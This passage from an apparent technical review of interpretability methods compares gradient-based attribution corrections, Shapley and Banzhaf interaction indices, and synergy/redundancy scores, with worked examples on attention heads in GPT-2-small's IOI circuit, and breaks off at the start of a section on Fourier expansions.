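With weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and the same values, the gradient for the first score is about 0.01. Ablating that score lowers the output by 0.02, from 0.98 to 0.96, but ablating the first two scores together lowers it by 0.98. Estimating the single effect more accurately would not help estimate the joint effect.

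Edin and colleagues searched for this in the attention patterns containing the most influential 1% of weights. They counted a case if at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and the g values of all such tokens were nearly equal. They found an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input, depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, ablating the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Because they selected for cases where redundancy should occur, the comparison confirms the mechanism but doesn't show what share of attention it affects.

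### Three changes to the gradient

Edin and colleagues' method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), leaves the model's forward pass alone and changes how gradients flow backwards.

GIM's first change is to recompute the softmax weights at a temperature of 2 during the backward pass, which makes them more even. In the example above, they become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. With these weights, the gradient formula gives 0.04 instead of 0.01, because the third token, which has a different value, now has a larger weight. Edin and colleagues chose this adjustment by experiment, and the adjusted gradient came closer than the ordinary one to the effect of ablating two scores together.

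The second change treats the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant, which removes the self-repair that comes from rescaling.

The third halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that may depend on the same component. Suppose a number X feeds both a query, 4X, and a key, 5X, and their product is the attention score. At X = 3 the score is 12 × 15 = 180, so setting X to zero lowers it by 180. The gradient is 120, which gives an estimated drop of 3 × 120 = 360. Halving the gradient to 60 gives the correct drop of 180.

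This double count comes from curvature, since the score is 20X², a function of one component. Halving the estimate is exact here only because the replacement value is zero. If X instead falls from 3 to 2, the true drop in the score is 100, the ordinary estimate is 120 and the halved estimate is 60. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by 2 is also too coarse when a component feeds the query much more than the key.

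GIM thus combines corrections for curvature with corrections meant to capture joint effects. It produces one score per component or connection, so it doesn't show which components interact or how strongly. It assumes that a change always affects all the interacting attention scores together. Edin and colleagues note that this may be false, and that the single effect is the right quantity if only one score changes. GIM also can't find an AND whose inputs are both off, because the gradient is zero and halving it doesn't change that.

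The softmax adjustment also appears to contribute the least. In a test on input features, Edin and colleagues removed each adjustment in turn and scored the resulting rankings by how far the output fell when they deleted the highest-ranked features. Removing the softmax adjustment usually shifted this score by a few hundredths and sometimes improved it, while removing either of the others often reduced it by 0.2 or more. They did not repeat this test for circuits.

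### The Hessian correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct for curvature directly by adding ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate. The full Hessian H would be enormous, but the correction needs only the product Hδ. To compute it, one takes the dot product of the gradient with δ and differentiates the result, which requires one extra backward pass. The correction is then half the dot product of δ with Hδ. In the query and key example, the corrected estimate is exactly 180 for the change from 3 to 0 and exactly 100 for the change from 3 to 2.

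The same quantity gives a reliability score, which is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. The score is 0.5 for the change from 3 to 0. A score near 1 means curvature could cancel or double the estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components, including 89% of all components with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The score is therefore better for deciding which estimates to recompute than for deciding which to reject.

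A single correction can overshoot when the patch is large. The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and recomputes the gradient and curvature at each. If the output is x³ and the patch moves x from 0 to 1, the true effect is 1, but the one-step estimate is 0 because the gradient and second derivative are both zero at the start. Two steps give 0.75 and five give 0.96, and the error shrinks as 1/K².

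Zhang and Wang compared these corrections with integrated gradients, an older method that averages the gradient at points along the path from the original activation to its replacement and multiplies the average by δ. If only one component changes, the result approaches that component's exact effect as the number of points grows. The table gives errors for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

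| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |

The five-step correction and ten-point integrated gradients each take ten backward passes per head. They were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and the correction was better on the other two. Zhang and Wang did not run integrated gradients on Llama-3.1-8B because ten points for each of its 1,024 heads would require 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which would take about 25 days per task on one GPU. The one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours on the larger models.

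Large errors remain on some tasks even with integrated gradients. The estimate should converge on the true effect as the number of points increases, but for Pythia-410M on the IOI task, the error rose from 17.3% to 18.5% when Zhang and Wang went from 10 points to 35. Some of this error must come from something other than curvature, unless the gradient changes too sharply for 35 points to capture.

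On GPT-2-small's IOI task, the one-step correction changed which heads would be included in a circuit. One head in an early layer had the seventh-largest true effect, 0.77, but attribution patching estimated 0.17 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th. It also raised the overlap with the top 20 heads from true patching from 95% to 100%. The reference is still true patching of single heads, so a head that matters only jointly would remain near the bottom of both rankings.

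In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patch a small sample of components and find that attribution patching's errors on a given prompt mostly have the same sign. They then shift all the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time patching the components with the highest estimates. It was also more accurate than multi-step correction and integrated gradients at the settings they tested. But the method only measures the effects of patching one component at a time, and Zhang and colleagues state that accurate single effects do not guarantee a faithful circuit when many components are changed together.

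### Why the correction leaves out pairs

The Hessian correction uses each component's own curvature and omits the cross terms. One reason Zhang and Wang give is that they want to rank single effects, which by definition cross terms don't influence. Success at that ranking is therefore not evidence that the method detects interactions. For the AND and OR in the first table, the correction is zero and the corrected estimates still predict no joint effect. The reliability score flags both inputs, because it is infinite by convention when the estimate is zero, but the correction then adds nothing.

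The second reason is the compute required, which Zhang and Wang say grows with the square of the number of components. Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs. In principle, 1,024 products per prompt would be enough to cover them all, because multiplying the Hessian by one component's δ gives that component's cross terms with all the others. That is feasible for heads, but much less so for the tens of thousands of features in an SAE's dictionary.

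Computing many corrections at once can introduce cross terms. An appendix to *When Attribution Patching Lies* describes computing every component's correction from a single Hessian-vector product that changes all components together. Taken literally, this gives component i half the sum of δ_iᵀH_ijδ_j over all components j, which mixes the component's own curvature with its cross terms. For an AND with both inputs off, each input would get ½, although neither has any effect alone. These scores would sum to the correct joint effect, but they would no longer estimate the effect of patching each input alone.

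In a related calculation, Zhang and colleagues give each component a random sign, so that the cross terms average out over many repetitions and only the curvature remains. Interactions appear in their formula as noise, and stronger interactions require more repetitions.

Integrated gradients also mix an input's own effect with its interactions if all components move together, as they do in EAP-IG, a common circuit-finding method. When both inputs to an AND go from 0 to 1 together, each input's gradient equals the other's current value, which averages ½ along the path, so each input gets a score of ½. Each input also gets ½ for an OR and for the sum a/2 + b/2. The scores add up to the correct joint effect in all three cases, which is better than predicting zero, but they are the same whether the inputs interact positively (AND), negatively (OR) or not at all (the sum).

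Even a full set of cross terms can miss an interaction if the function bends sharply. The earlier ReLU version of AND, ReLU(a + b − 1), is flat around (0, 0), so all its first and second derivatives there are zero, including the cross derivative. Running the model with both inputs on does reveal the effect.

Omitting interactions matters more when components are finer. Suppose the output is x² and x goes from 0 to 1. If x is a single component, the whole effect is curvature along its own patch, and the Hessian correction recovers it. If x is instead the sum of ten features that each contribute 0.1, adding any one of them alone raises the output by 0.01. The single effects then sum to 0.1, and the remaining 0.9, which was curvature when x was one component, comes from interactions.

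This may help explain why attribution patching works so well for individual SAE features. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 features in each of two layers of GPT-2-small on IOI. The correlation between the uncorrected estimates and the true single-feature effects was at least 0.9996. The Hessian correction still reduced the average error by more than 80%, but that error was already small. The same features could still interact strongly, because each patch makes only a small change, while changing several features together can make a large one.

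### Local fixes and circuit scores

Zhang and Wang argue that earlier corrections to attribution patching fail because they use local information about the component, while most of the error comes from the rest of the network. In three model families, the full network's curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting with the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%, larger than with no correction.

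This is good evidence against using a neuron's own curvature as a correction. It is weaker evidence against the two methods they criticise, because neither makes that correction. Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention softmax exactly, and GIM changes the gradient as it passes through each attention and normalisation layer.

Zhang and Wang also tested GIM. Its error on the five most important heads was significantly higher than that of plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On GPT-2-small's IOI task, for example, the error was 55% with GIM and 18% with plain attribution patching. But in a separate comparison on Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%, and the Hessian correction reduced it to 1.0%. The baseline error for the same model was at least 22% in the main comparison, so the two comparisons evidently measure different things. GIM may improve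 the estimates for typical heads but distort those for the most important ones.

GIM is designed to depart from single effects, so a large error of this kind is not necessarily a fault. A fairer test is whether the resulting circuits work. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) builds circuits of increasing size from a method's scores, ablates everything outside each circuit, and measures how much of the model's performance the circuit recovers. The CPR score is the average recovery across sizes (higher is better), and the CMD score is the average distance from full recovery (lower is better).

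In the next table, GIM's figures come from Edin and colleagues, and the rest come from Zhang and Wang. MCQA is a set of simple multiple-choice questions, and ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions. The two papers agree closely on the uncorrected EAP baseline in every row except ARC-Easy, where Edin and colleagues report a CPR of 1.08.

| Model and task | CPR: EAP | CPR: EAP-IG | CPR: five-step correction | CPR: GIM | CMD: five-step correction | CMD: GIM |
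|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small, IOI | 1.19 | 1.83 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | 0.27 | 1.64 | 1.76 | 2.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MCQA | 0.86 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 2.47 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 1.28 | 3.29 | 2.15 | 3.54 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MCQA | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.97 | 2.52 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ARC-Easy | 1.43 | 1.60 | 1.94 | 2.36 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

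GIM has the higher CPR on five of the six rows and ties on the other. On CMD, each method wins two rows and they tie on two. A CPR above 1 means that the circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the whole model does. A method can achieve this by leaving out components that oppose the right answer, such as the negative name-mover heads in GPT-2-small. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM does well on CPR because it distinguishes helpful from opposing components. They consider CMD flawed because it ignores the sign of the scores and penalises methods for detecting opposing components. But a circuit that outperforms the model is not a faithful copy of it, and GIM has no clear advantage in closeness to the model over a method that targets single effects.

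Exact patching of every edge, which has no approximation error, scored a CPR of only 1.21 on Qwen2.5-0.5B's IOI task, well below GIM's 2.02, and its CMD was 0.49. The five-step correction approximates the same single-edge effects but scored a CPR of 1.76 and a CMD of 0.02. An approximation should not beat the quantity it approximates by so much, so the low score probably reflects some difference in how the researchers ran exact patching, rather than a problem with using single effects to build circuits.

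## What do Shapley values hide, and what do interaction indices add?

Removal and restoration tests measure a component's effect only with everything else on or everything else off, but most combinations lie between these extremes. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages the component's effect over all combinations of the other components. This average merges the component's own effect with its share of every interaction, so components that work in different ways can get the same score. Interaction indices also score pairs and larger groups, which recovers some of the information the Shapley value loses. But most of these indices are averages too, and different indices can give different answers about whether two components help or hinder each other.

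### One half in every case

Start with every component off and switch them on one at a time in a random order. A's Shapley value is the average change in output when A comes on, taken over all possible orders. With two components, A comes before B in half of the orders and after B in the other half, so its Shapley value is

½[f(A only) − f(neither)] + ½[f(both) − f(B only)].

This is the average of A's restoration effect and its removal effect. For the five earlier cases it gives:

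| Case | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ½ | ½ | +1 |
| OR | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| Sum | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Inhibition (A on, B off) | ½ | −½ | −1 |

AND, OR and the sum get identical Shapley values, although their interaction terms I(AB) are 1, −1 and 0. This happens because the Shapley value splits each term I(T) of the expansion equally among the members of T. With two components, A therefore gets I(A) + ½ I(AB), which is 0 + ½ for AND, 1 − ½ for OR and ½ + 0 for the sum.

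No cleverer single score would avoid this without giving up something else. As Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) recount in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, the Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the output with everything on minus the output with everything off.
- Symmetry: interchangeable components get equal scores.
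- Linearity: the score for a sum of two outputs is the sum of the two scores.
- Dummy: a component that never changes the output gets zero.

Efficiency and symmetry alone force the result here, because two interchangeable components have to share a total of 1.

Because it averages over all orders, the Shapley value can detect a cause that both simple tests miss. In (A OR B) AND C, both tests give A a score of zero. A turns the output on if it is added after C and before B, which happens in one of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 1/6, while C's is 2/3. But the Shapley value doesn't show which other components a cause depends on.

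Shapley values can also miss causes. Both components of an exclusive-or get zero, because each raises the output when it comes on before the other and lowers it when it comes on after, and these effects cancel. This matters when researchers use the scores of individual features as a filter. Two of the models Dhamdhere and colleagues studied had too many input features to test every combination, so they measured interactions only among a few features with high integrated gradients scores. A filter based on Shapley values would discard both components of an exclusive-or before researchers could measure their interaction.

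Integrated gradients with all components moving together gave the same three scores of ½ in the previous section. The two methods agree when the output follows the polynomial in a, b and so on that matches it at every on/off combination, such as a + b − ab for OR. Averaging this polynomial's gradient along the straight line from all off to all on gives exactly the Shapley values. A real network may not follow the polynomial between the on and off states, so the two methods can differ.

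### Averaging a pair's interaction over contexts

Call the state of the other components the context. If T is the set of other components that are on, the pair difference is

D(T) = f(T with A and B) − f(T with A) − f(T with B) + f(T).

Most pairwise indices are weighted averages of D(T) and differ only in the weights. With n components, the Banzhaf interaction index weights all 2^(n−2) contexts equally. The Shapley interaction index gives each context size the same total weight, so a context with t components on gets a weight of t!(n − t − 2)!/(n − 1)!. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) treats both as members of a family whose weights can be any suitable function of context size. Computing exact values takes 2^n runs, so larger problems need sampling or a fitted model.

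The single-component versions of these indices are the Shapley value, which weights all context sizes equally, and the Banzhaf value, which weights all contexts equally. The Shapley interaction index of A and B is A's Shapley value when B is always on, minus A's Shapley value when B is always off.

The choice of weights matters most when an interaction appears in few contexts. In an AND of ten components, A and B interact only when the other eight are all on. The Banzhaf index weights all 256 contexts equally, so it is 1/256. The Shapley index gives equal weight to each of the nine possible context sizes, and only one context has all eight components on, so it is 1/9. Both values are valid, but the Banzhaf index treats the other components as on or off at random, while the Shapley index puts far more weight on contexts where the model is almost intact or almost fully ablated.

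Ma and colleagues average a pair's interaction over random subsets of SAE features, including each feature with probability one half. This average is the Banzhaf index. To measure how much of the variation pairs explain, they sum the squares of these averages. A pair whose interaction changes sign between contexts therefore contributes little, however strong the interaction is in each context.

### When the average is zero

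Parity is the simplest complete cancellation. Suppose the output is 1 when an odd number of three components are on, and 0 otherwise. With C off, the pair difference for A and B is

0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2.

With C on, it is

1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = +2.

The average is zero under both the Shapley and Banzhaf weights, even though in each context A and B interact as strongly as any two components can when the output lies between 0 and 1.

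The third-order term is 1 − 0 + 3 − 0 = 4. It equals the change in the pair difference when C is switched on, from −2 to +2, so it captures the interaction that cancels out in the pair average. Someone who computes only single and pair scores will miss this interaction. Each component's Banzhaf value is also zero, because switching it on raises the output in two contexts and lowers it in the other two. The best pairwise fit over all eight combinations, weighted equally, is therefore a constant ½, which explains none of the variation.

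A majority vote behaves similarly to parity and may seem less contrived. Suppose the output is 1 when at least two of three components are on. A and B form an AND when C is off, so their interaction is +1, and an OR when C is on, so it is −1. The average is again zero, and the third-order term is −2. Dhamdhere and colleagues find both numbers unintuitive and count them against the Shapley interaction index. But the −2 can be read simply as C turning a synergistic pair into a redundant one.

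The same cancellation occurs with more than three components. If the output turns on when at least m of n components are on, A and B have an interaction of +1 when exactly m − 2 others are on, −1 when exactly m − 1 others are on, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley interaction index gives the same total weight to each possible number of other components that are on, so the +1 and −1 cancel for every m from 2 to n − 1. For example, if a model's output requires any three of its ten relevant heads, the index would be zero for every pair of heads.

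### Making the scores add up

The Shapley interaction index has another awkward property: its scores don't add up to the change in output. Consider the example that Dhamdhere and colleagues use,

f = a + b + c + k·abc,

where each component contributes 1 and all three together contribute an extra k. The Shapley interaction index assigns k/2 to each of the three pairs, so the pairs sum to 3k/2 although the interaction is worth only k.

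One repair is to subtract half of each pair score from the Shapley values of its two members. Each Shapley value is 1 + k/3, and each component belongs to two pairs, so each component's single score becomes 1 − k/6. (Dhamdhere and colleagues give 1 − k/3, but then the total would be too small.) The single scores are negative when k is above 6, even though every component helps in every context.

Efficiency and the other three axioms determine a unique rule for scoring single features, but *SHAP-IQ* (2023) notes that they allow many rules for scoring interactions, so each interaction index needs a further condition. The Shapley interaction index satisfies the condition that links a pair's score to the change in a single feature's score, but it does not satisfy efficiency. The other two main indices satisfy efficiency, but they require choosing the explanation's highest interaction order in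 advance.

The Shapley-Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues adds a condition about pure interactions, where the output changes only if every member of a group is on. If the explanation goes up to pairs, a pure interaction among three components must not affect the single scores and is split equally among the pairs. A component's single score is the effect of switching it on with everything else off. The score for a pair A and B is the average of D(T) over random orders of the components, where T is the set of components that come before both A and B. This gives small contexts more weight. With three components, for example, the context with C off has a weight of 2/3 and the one with C on has a weight of 1/3.

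*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that the scores add up to the same total in every order, so averaging them over any distribution of orders preserves that total. Efficiency alone therefore doesn't justify treating all orders as equally likely.

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) scores single components and pairs so that the scores inside any set add up to approximately the output with that set on. It chooses the scores that minimise the weighted squared error over all sets, and requires the sum to be exact for the empty set and the full one. Sets that are almost empty or almost full get the most weight. With eleven components, a set of one gets 126 times as much weight as a set of five. Weighting all sets equally and dropping the exact constraints gives a related index, Faith-Banzhaf. Ma and colleagues fit their pairwise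 models by least squares to uniformly sampled subsets, so those models estimate Faith-Banzhaf.

The next table applies these measures to three functions of three components. Each cell gives the score of one component, then of one pair, and the last row gives the third-order term.

| Measure | AND of three | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value and interaction index | ⅓, ½ | ⅓, 0 | ⅓, 0 |
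| Banzhaf value and interaction index | ¼, ½ | ½, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor up to pairs | 0, ⅓ | 0, ⅓ | 1, −⅔ |
| Faith-Shap up to pairs | −⅙, ½ | ⅓, 0 | ⅓, 0 |
| Third-order term | 1 | −2 | 4 |

Shapley-Taylor cannot tell the AND from the majority vote, and Faith-Shap cannot tell the majority vote from parity. The third-order term separates all three.

The indices disagree because an explanation limited to pairs must fold the third-order term into the lower-order scores, and each index does this differently. For the AND of three components, Shapley-Taylor assigns the whole term to the pairs. Its scores add up to 0 with one component on and ⅓ with two on, while the true output is 0 in both cases. Faith-Shap makes the single scores negative and the pair scores larger, so the sums are −⅙ with one on and +⅙ with two on. This halves the total squared error but gives negative scores to components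 that never lower the output.

Tsai and colleagues construct an example in which the indices disagree even on the sign of the pair score. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1, and each pair loses 0.1 through poor cooperation, so the natural scores are about +1 per person and −0.1 per pair. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 and −0.091. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, because one person alone achieves nothing. The total output of 5.5 is then split among the 55 pairs, so each pair gets +0.1 and the people appear to help one another. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair exactly 0, because the effect of the two-person minimum cancels the loss from poor cooperation.

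The example favours Faith-Shap because the question is what happens in typical groups. Shapley-Taylor's single scores would be right for someone who wanted to know what each person can do alone.

What a researcher computes may also differ from the index they name. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, report Shapley-Taylor interactions between input words and find that these are often stronger inside idioms than between other words at similar distances. However, their formula compares the full sentence with versions that lack one word, the other word or both. This gives the pair difference only when all other words are present, not an average over orders. They also take the length of the resulting vector, which discards the sign, so their scores can show that two words interact but not whether they are synergistic or redundant.

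### Separate scores for unique, redundant and synergistic contribution

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, argue that no signed pair score is sufficient and propose three scores per component instead. Their main theorem concerns the parity of three random bits under a different baseline, where removing an input replaces it with a fresh random bit instead of switching it off. If any input is removed, the expected output is ½, whatever the values of the others. So all single and pair terms are zero, and the third-order term is +½ or −½ depending on the inputs' parity.

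According to the theorem, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give every pair a score of zero, whereas the Shapley interaction index gives +¼ or −¼. The zeros hold only if the indices are computed up to order three or higher, in which case they also include the full third-order term. If they stop at pairs, Shapley-Taylor gives ±⅙ and Faith-Shap gives ±¼. So the theorem shows that pair scores alone don't describe a three-way interaction, but it doesn't show that these indices fail to capture it. Aghilar and colleagues state that the result is exact for three-input exclusive-or and is not a general impossibility.

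Their alternative looks at how much a component helps in every context and keeps the extremes. The gain is the reduction in the model's loss when the component comes on. Each component then gets three scores:

- Unique contribution (U): the smallest gain in any context.
- Redundant contribution (R): the gain with everything else off, minus the smallest gain.
- Synergistic contribution (S): the largest gain in any context, minus the gain with everything else off.

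The three add up to the largest gain. Using the rise in output as the gain, the earlier cases look like this:

| Case | Component | U | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | either | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | either | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | either | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | either | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Inhibition | A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Inhibition | B | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The three scores distinguish AND, OR and the sum, which the Shapley value could not do. With two components, they only rearrange the removal and restoration effects, but with more components they add information because they cover every context. In (A OR B) AND C, A's gain is 1 when C is on and B is off, so A has a synergy score of 1 even though it fails both simple tests.

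The label "redundant" can still mislead, because it covers any component that helps less in some context than it does alone. A component that another one inhibits therefore gets the same scores as a component with a backup. The choice of baseline can also reverse the label. For parity with absent inputs set to zero, each component scores U = −1, R = 2 and S = 0, so it appears redundant and not synergistic. If random bits replace the zeros, each component scores U = 0, R = 0 and S = ½, so it appears purely synergistic.

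Aghilar and colleagues also tested the method on small trained networks. On data with a known mixture of roles, U correlated with the true values at 0.98 and pair synergy at 0.91, but pair redundancy reached only 0.26. The method's synergy scores are therefore better supported than its redundancy scores, which are the ones used to search for backups.

They also report that their scores recover up to 411 times more signal than pair indices on three-way exclusive-or. This ratio divides their scores by the pair index, so it mainly reflects how close the index is to zero. Their theorem predicts a ratio of about 2 for the Shapley interaction index on any one input. The reported figure is probably larger because index values of +¼ and −¼ on different inputs cancel.

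### Ten heads of the IOI circuit

Aghilar and colleagues tested the method on ten attention heads from the IOI circuit in GPT-2-small. Ten heads have only 1,024 on/off combinations, so they ran all of them, with five different samples of prompts. They replaced each ablated head's output with its average and measured the logit margin between the right name and the repeated one. This took about 21 minutes on one CPU. They then extended the analysis to 26 heads.

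The table shows five of the heads, each named as layer.head. A head's single effect is the rise in the margin when only that head is on and the others in the study are ablated.

| Head | Role | Single effect | U | R | S | Single effect, 26 heads | S, 26 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name-mover | −0.05 | −0.27 | 0.22 | 0.59 | −0.53 | 2.56 |
| 9.6 | Name-mover | 0.15 | −1.21 | 1.37 | 0.04 | −0.30 | 0.64 |
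| 10.0 | Name-mover | −0.24 | −0.25 | 0.01 | 1.02 | −0.62 | 1.59 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.98 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 1.35 | 0.02 | 2.57 |

Aghilar and colleagues describe heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11 as nearly invisible to patching one head at a time but important in pairs. This description fits 4.11 best, since its single effect is almost zero and its pair synergy with the induction head 5.5 is 0.28, with no measured redundancy. The pairing makes sense because previous-token heads like 4.11 feed induction heads. The evidence for 9.9 and 10.0 is less direct. The S column compares a head's effect in its best context with its single effect, and that context may include many other heads, so a high S does not by itself show synergy with any one partner. Head 10.0 also has a single effect of −0.24, which is not close to zero.

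The phrase "invisible to patching" also applies to only one kind of patching. The single effect here is measured by restoring one head while nine others are ablated. Name-movers depend on the S-inhibition heads, so restoring a name-mover without them should achieve little. Removing one head from the intact model would measure a different effect and could give a different result.

Aghilar and colleagues score a pair's synergy by its largest positive interaction over all contexts and its redundancy by its largest negative one. Induction and S-inhibition heads are the clearest synergistic combination, with an average synergy of 0.38 and almost no redundancy. This result holds with 26 heads, where synergy averages 0.48 and redundancy 0.05. The duplicate-token head 3.0 and the induction head 5.5 show only redundancy (0.23), which fits the idea that either can signal a repeated name. With 26 heads,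 however, pairs of these two types average 0.20 for synergy and 0.24 for redundancy, so they no longer show only redundancy.

The study's results do not support its claim that heads with the same role are mainly redundant. Among the ten heads, average synergy is higher than average redundancy for pairs of name-movers (0.27 versus 0.17) and for pairs of S-inhibition heads (0.20 versus 0.04). With 26 heads, redundancy is slightly higher than synergy in both groups.

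The negative name-movers, which are included only in the larger study, show how the redundancy label can mislead. Head 10.7 has the highest redundancy score, 3.07. It raises the margin by 1.05 when it is the only head on and lowers it by 2.02 in its worst context. The head therefore switches from helping the right answer to opposing it, which doesn't indicate that another head does the same job. It may suppress whichever name it attends to, which would help only when that name is the wrong one.

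### The trouble with maxima

Averaging a pair's interaction over contexts can cancel real effects, but taking the maximum instead exaggerates noise. Suppose two of ten heads never interact, and the estimate of their pair difference in each of the 256 contexts has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest error will typically be about 0.14 and the most negative about −0.14, so the pair will seem both synergistic and redundant. Aghilar and colleagues prove a worst-case bound that if every measured loss is within ε of its true value, U is within 2ε of its true value, and R and S are within 4ε of theirs. They do not correct for the upward bias of a maximum.

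Noise is probably a minor problem in the ten-head test, since it covers every combination and most head scores varied by no more than 0.03 between prompt samples. Rare contexts are a bigger concern. In an AND of ten components, a single context out of 256 gives every pair a synergy score of 1. A context with seven of the ten heads ablated also counts as much as one close to the working model, even though the model never runs with that many heads missing.

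Maxima also depend on how many components a study includes. Every context in the ten-head study is also a context in the 26-head study, with the extra sixteen heads on. The largest gain therefore cannot fall, apart from sampling error, and it rose for all ten heads. The single effect changes too, because "everything else off" means 25 heads are off instead of nine. Head 8.6's single effect drops from substantial (0.47) to almost zero (0.02), although the model is the same.

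### Choosing a measure

Different questions call for different measures:

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| How can we divide the total change in output among single components? | Shapley value |
| Do A and B interact in one particular state, such as the intact model? | Pair difference in that state, without averaging |
| How do A and B interact on average when the others are on or off at random? | Banzhaf interaction index |
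| How does having B on change A's Shapley value? | Shapley interaction index |
| How does the output build up from a fully ablated model? | Shapley-Taylor |
| Which pairwise model best predicts untested combinations? | Faith-Banzhaf, or Faith-Shap if the total must be exact |
| Does A matter in any context at all? | Largest and smallest gains, checked on fresh prompts |

The pair difference with everything else on is the most direct measure of a backup in a model that is otherwise working normally. Averaging over all contexts dilutes it with states in which half the circuit is missing. Reporting the spread of the pair difference alongside its average would also reveal cancellations. For parity, the average is 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

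All of these measures start from a function that assigns an output to each combination of components, but none determines what that function should be. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods for input features, that every attribution method makes assumptions and that researchers should report the ones they make.

Researchers must choose the components before they can compute any index. When Ma and colleagues rotated the directions of a group of SAE features, the measured interactions changed, even though the group's total contribution and the rest of the network stayed the same. Whether two components interact can therefore depend on how the activation is split into components.

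The baseline matters because a feature can be turned "off" in several ways. Sarpong and Commey distinguish replacing a missing value independently of the others from drawing it from cases that match the values still present. The two methods agree only if the values are statistically independent. Suppose the model's output copies A, B always equals A in the data, and both are 1 on half of all inputs. On an input where both are 1, independent replacement gives A a Shapley value of ½ and B zero, with no interaction. With matched replacement, B determines the value filled in for A, so each gets ¼ and their interaction is −½. This apparent redundancy comes from the data, since the model never uses B. Ablation replaces components directly, so it avoids this particular confusion.

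The choice of output measure can matter as much as the choice of index. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained probes (small classifiers) to predict the sentiment of film reviews from SAE features in GPT-2-small. They computed Shapley values for the probes' output. Then they strengthened each of 116 features in the language model and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

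The size of the Shapley values correlated only weakly with the size of these effects (0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a nonlinear one), and their signs were not significantly related. A linear probe has no interactions between features, so hidden interactions inside the probe cannot explain its weak correlation. A more likely reason is that the Shapley values describe what predicts a review's sentiment, while the interventions measure what makes GPT-2 prefer one word to another. Attribution methods agreed with one another much better (0.42 to 0.80 for the nonlinear probe) than with the interventions, so their agreement is poor evidence that any of them has found a cause.

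## Can interacting groups be found by ablating random subsets?

Before computing an interaction index, a researcher has to decide which groups to score. A set of 100 components contains 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million groups of five. A set of 1,000 contains about 8 trillion groups of five.

Ablating random subsets makes the search easier because each run gives some information about every group. For example, switching each component off with probability one half removes both members of a backup pair in a quarter of the runs.

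*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) applied this idea to the internal components of image models. It ablated random sets of convolution filters or weight-matrix rows, fitted a linear regression to the outputs, and tested the regression's predictions on new subsets. Such a regression would detect two components that back each other up, but it has only first-order terms, so it could not distinguish them from two components whose effects add up. Ma and colleagues also fitted a term for every pair of features, using 16 SAE features at a time. Larger sets and higher orders have too many terms to fit them all, so a method has to select the important ones.

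### The Fourier expansion

SPEX and ProxySPEX, two methods for selecting terms, use the Fourier expansion. Let x be +1 for a component that is on and −1 for one that is off. Any function of n on/off components can then be written as

f = the sum over all groups T of F(T) × (the product of x over the members of T).

The coefficient F(T) is the average, over all 2^n combinations, of the output times that product. For the empty group the product is 1, so its coefficient is the average output. (The papers use −1 for on, which reverses the sign of every term with an odd number of members.)

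| Case | Constant | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |
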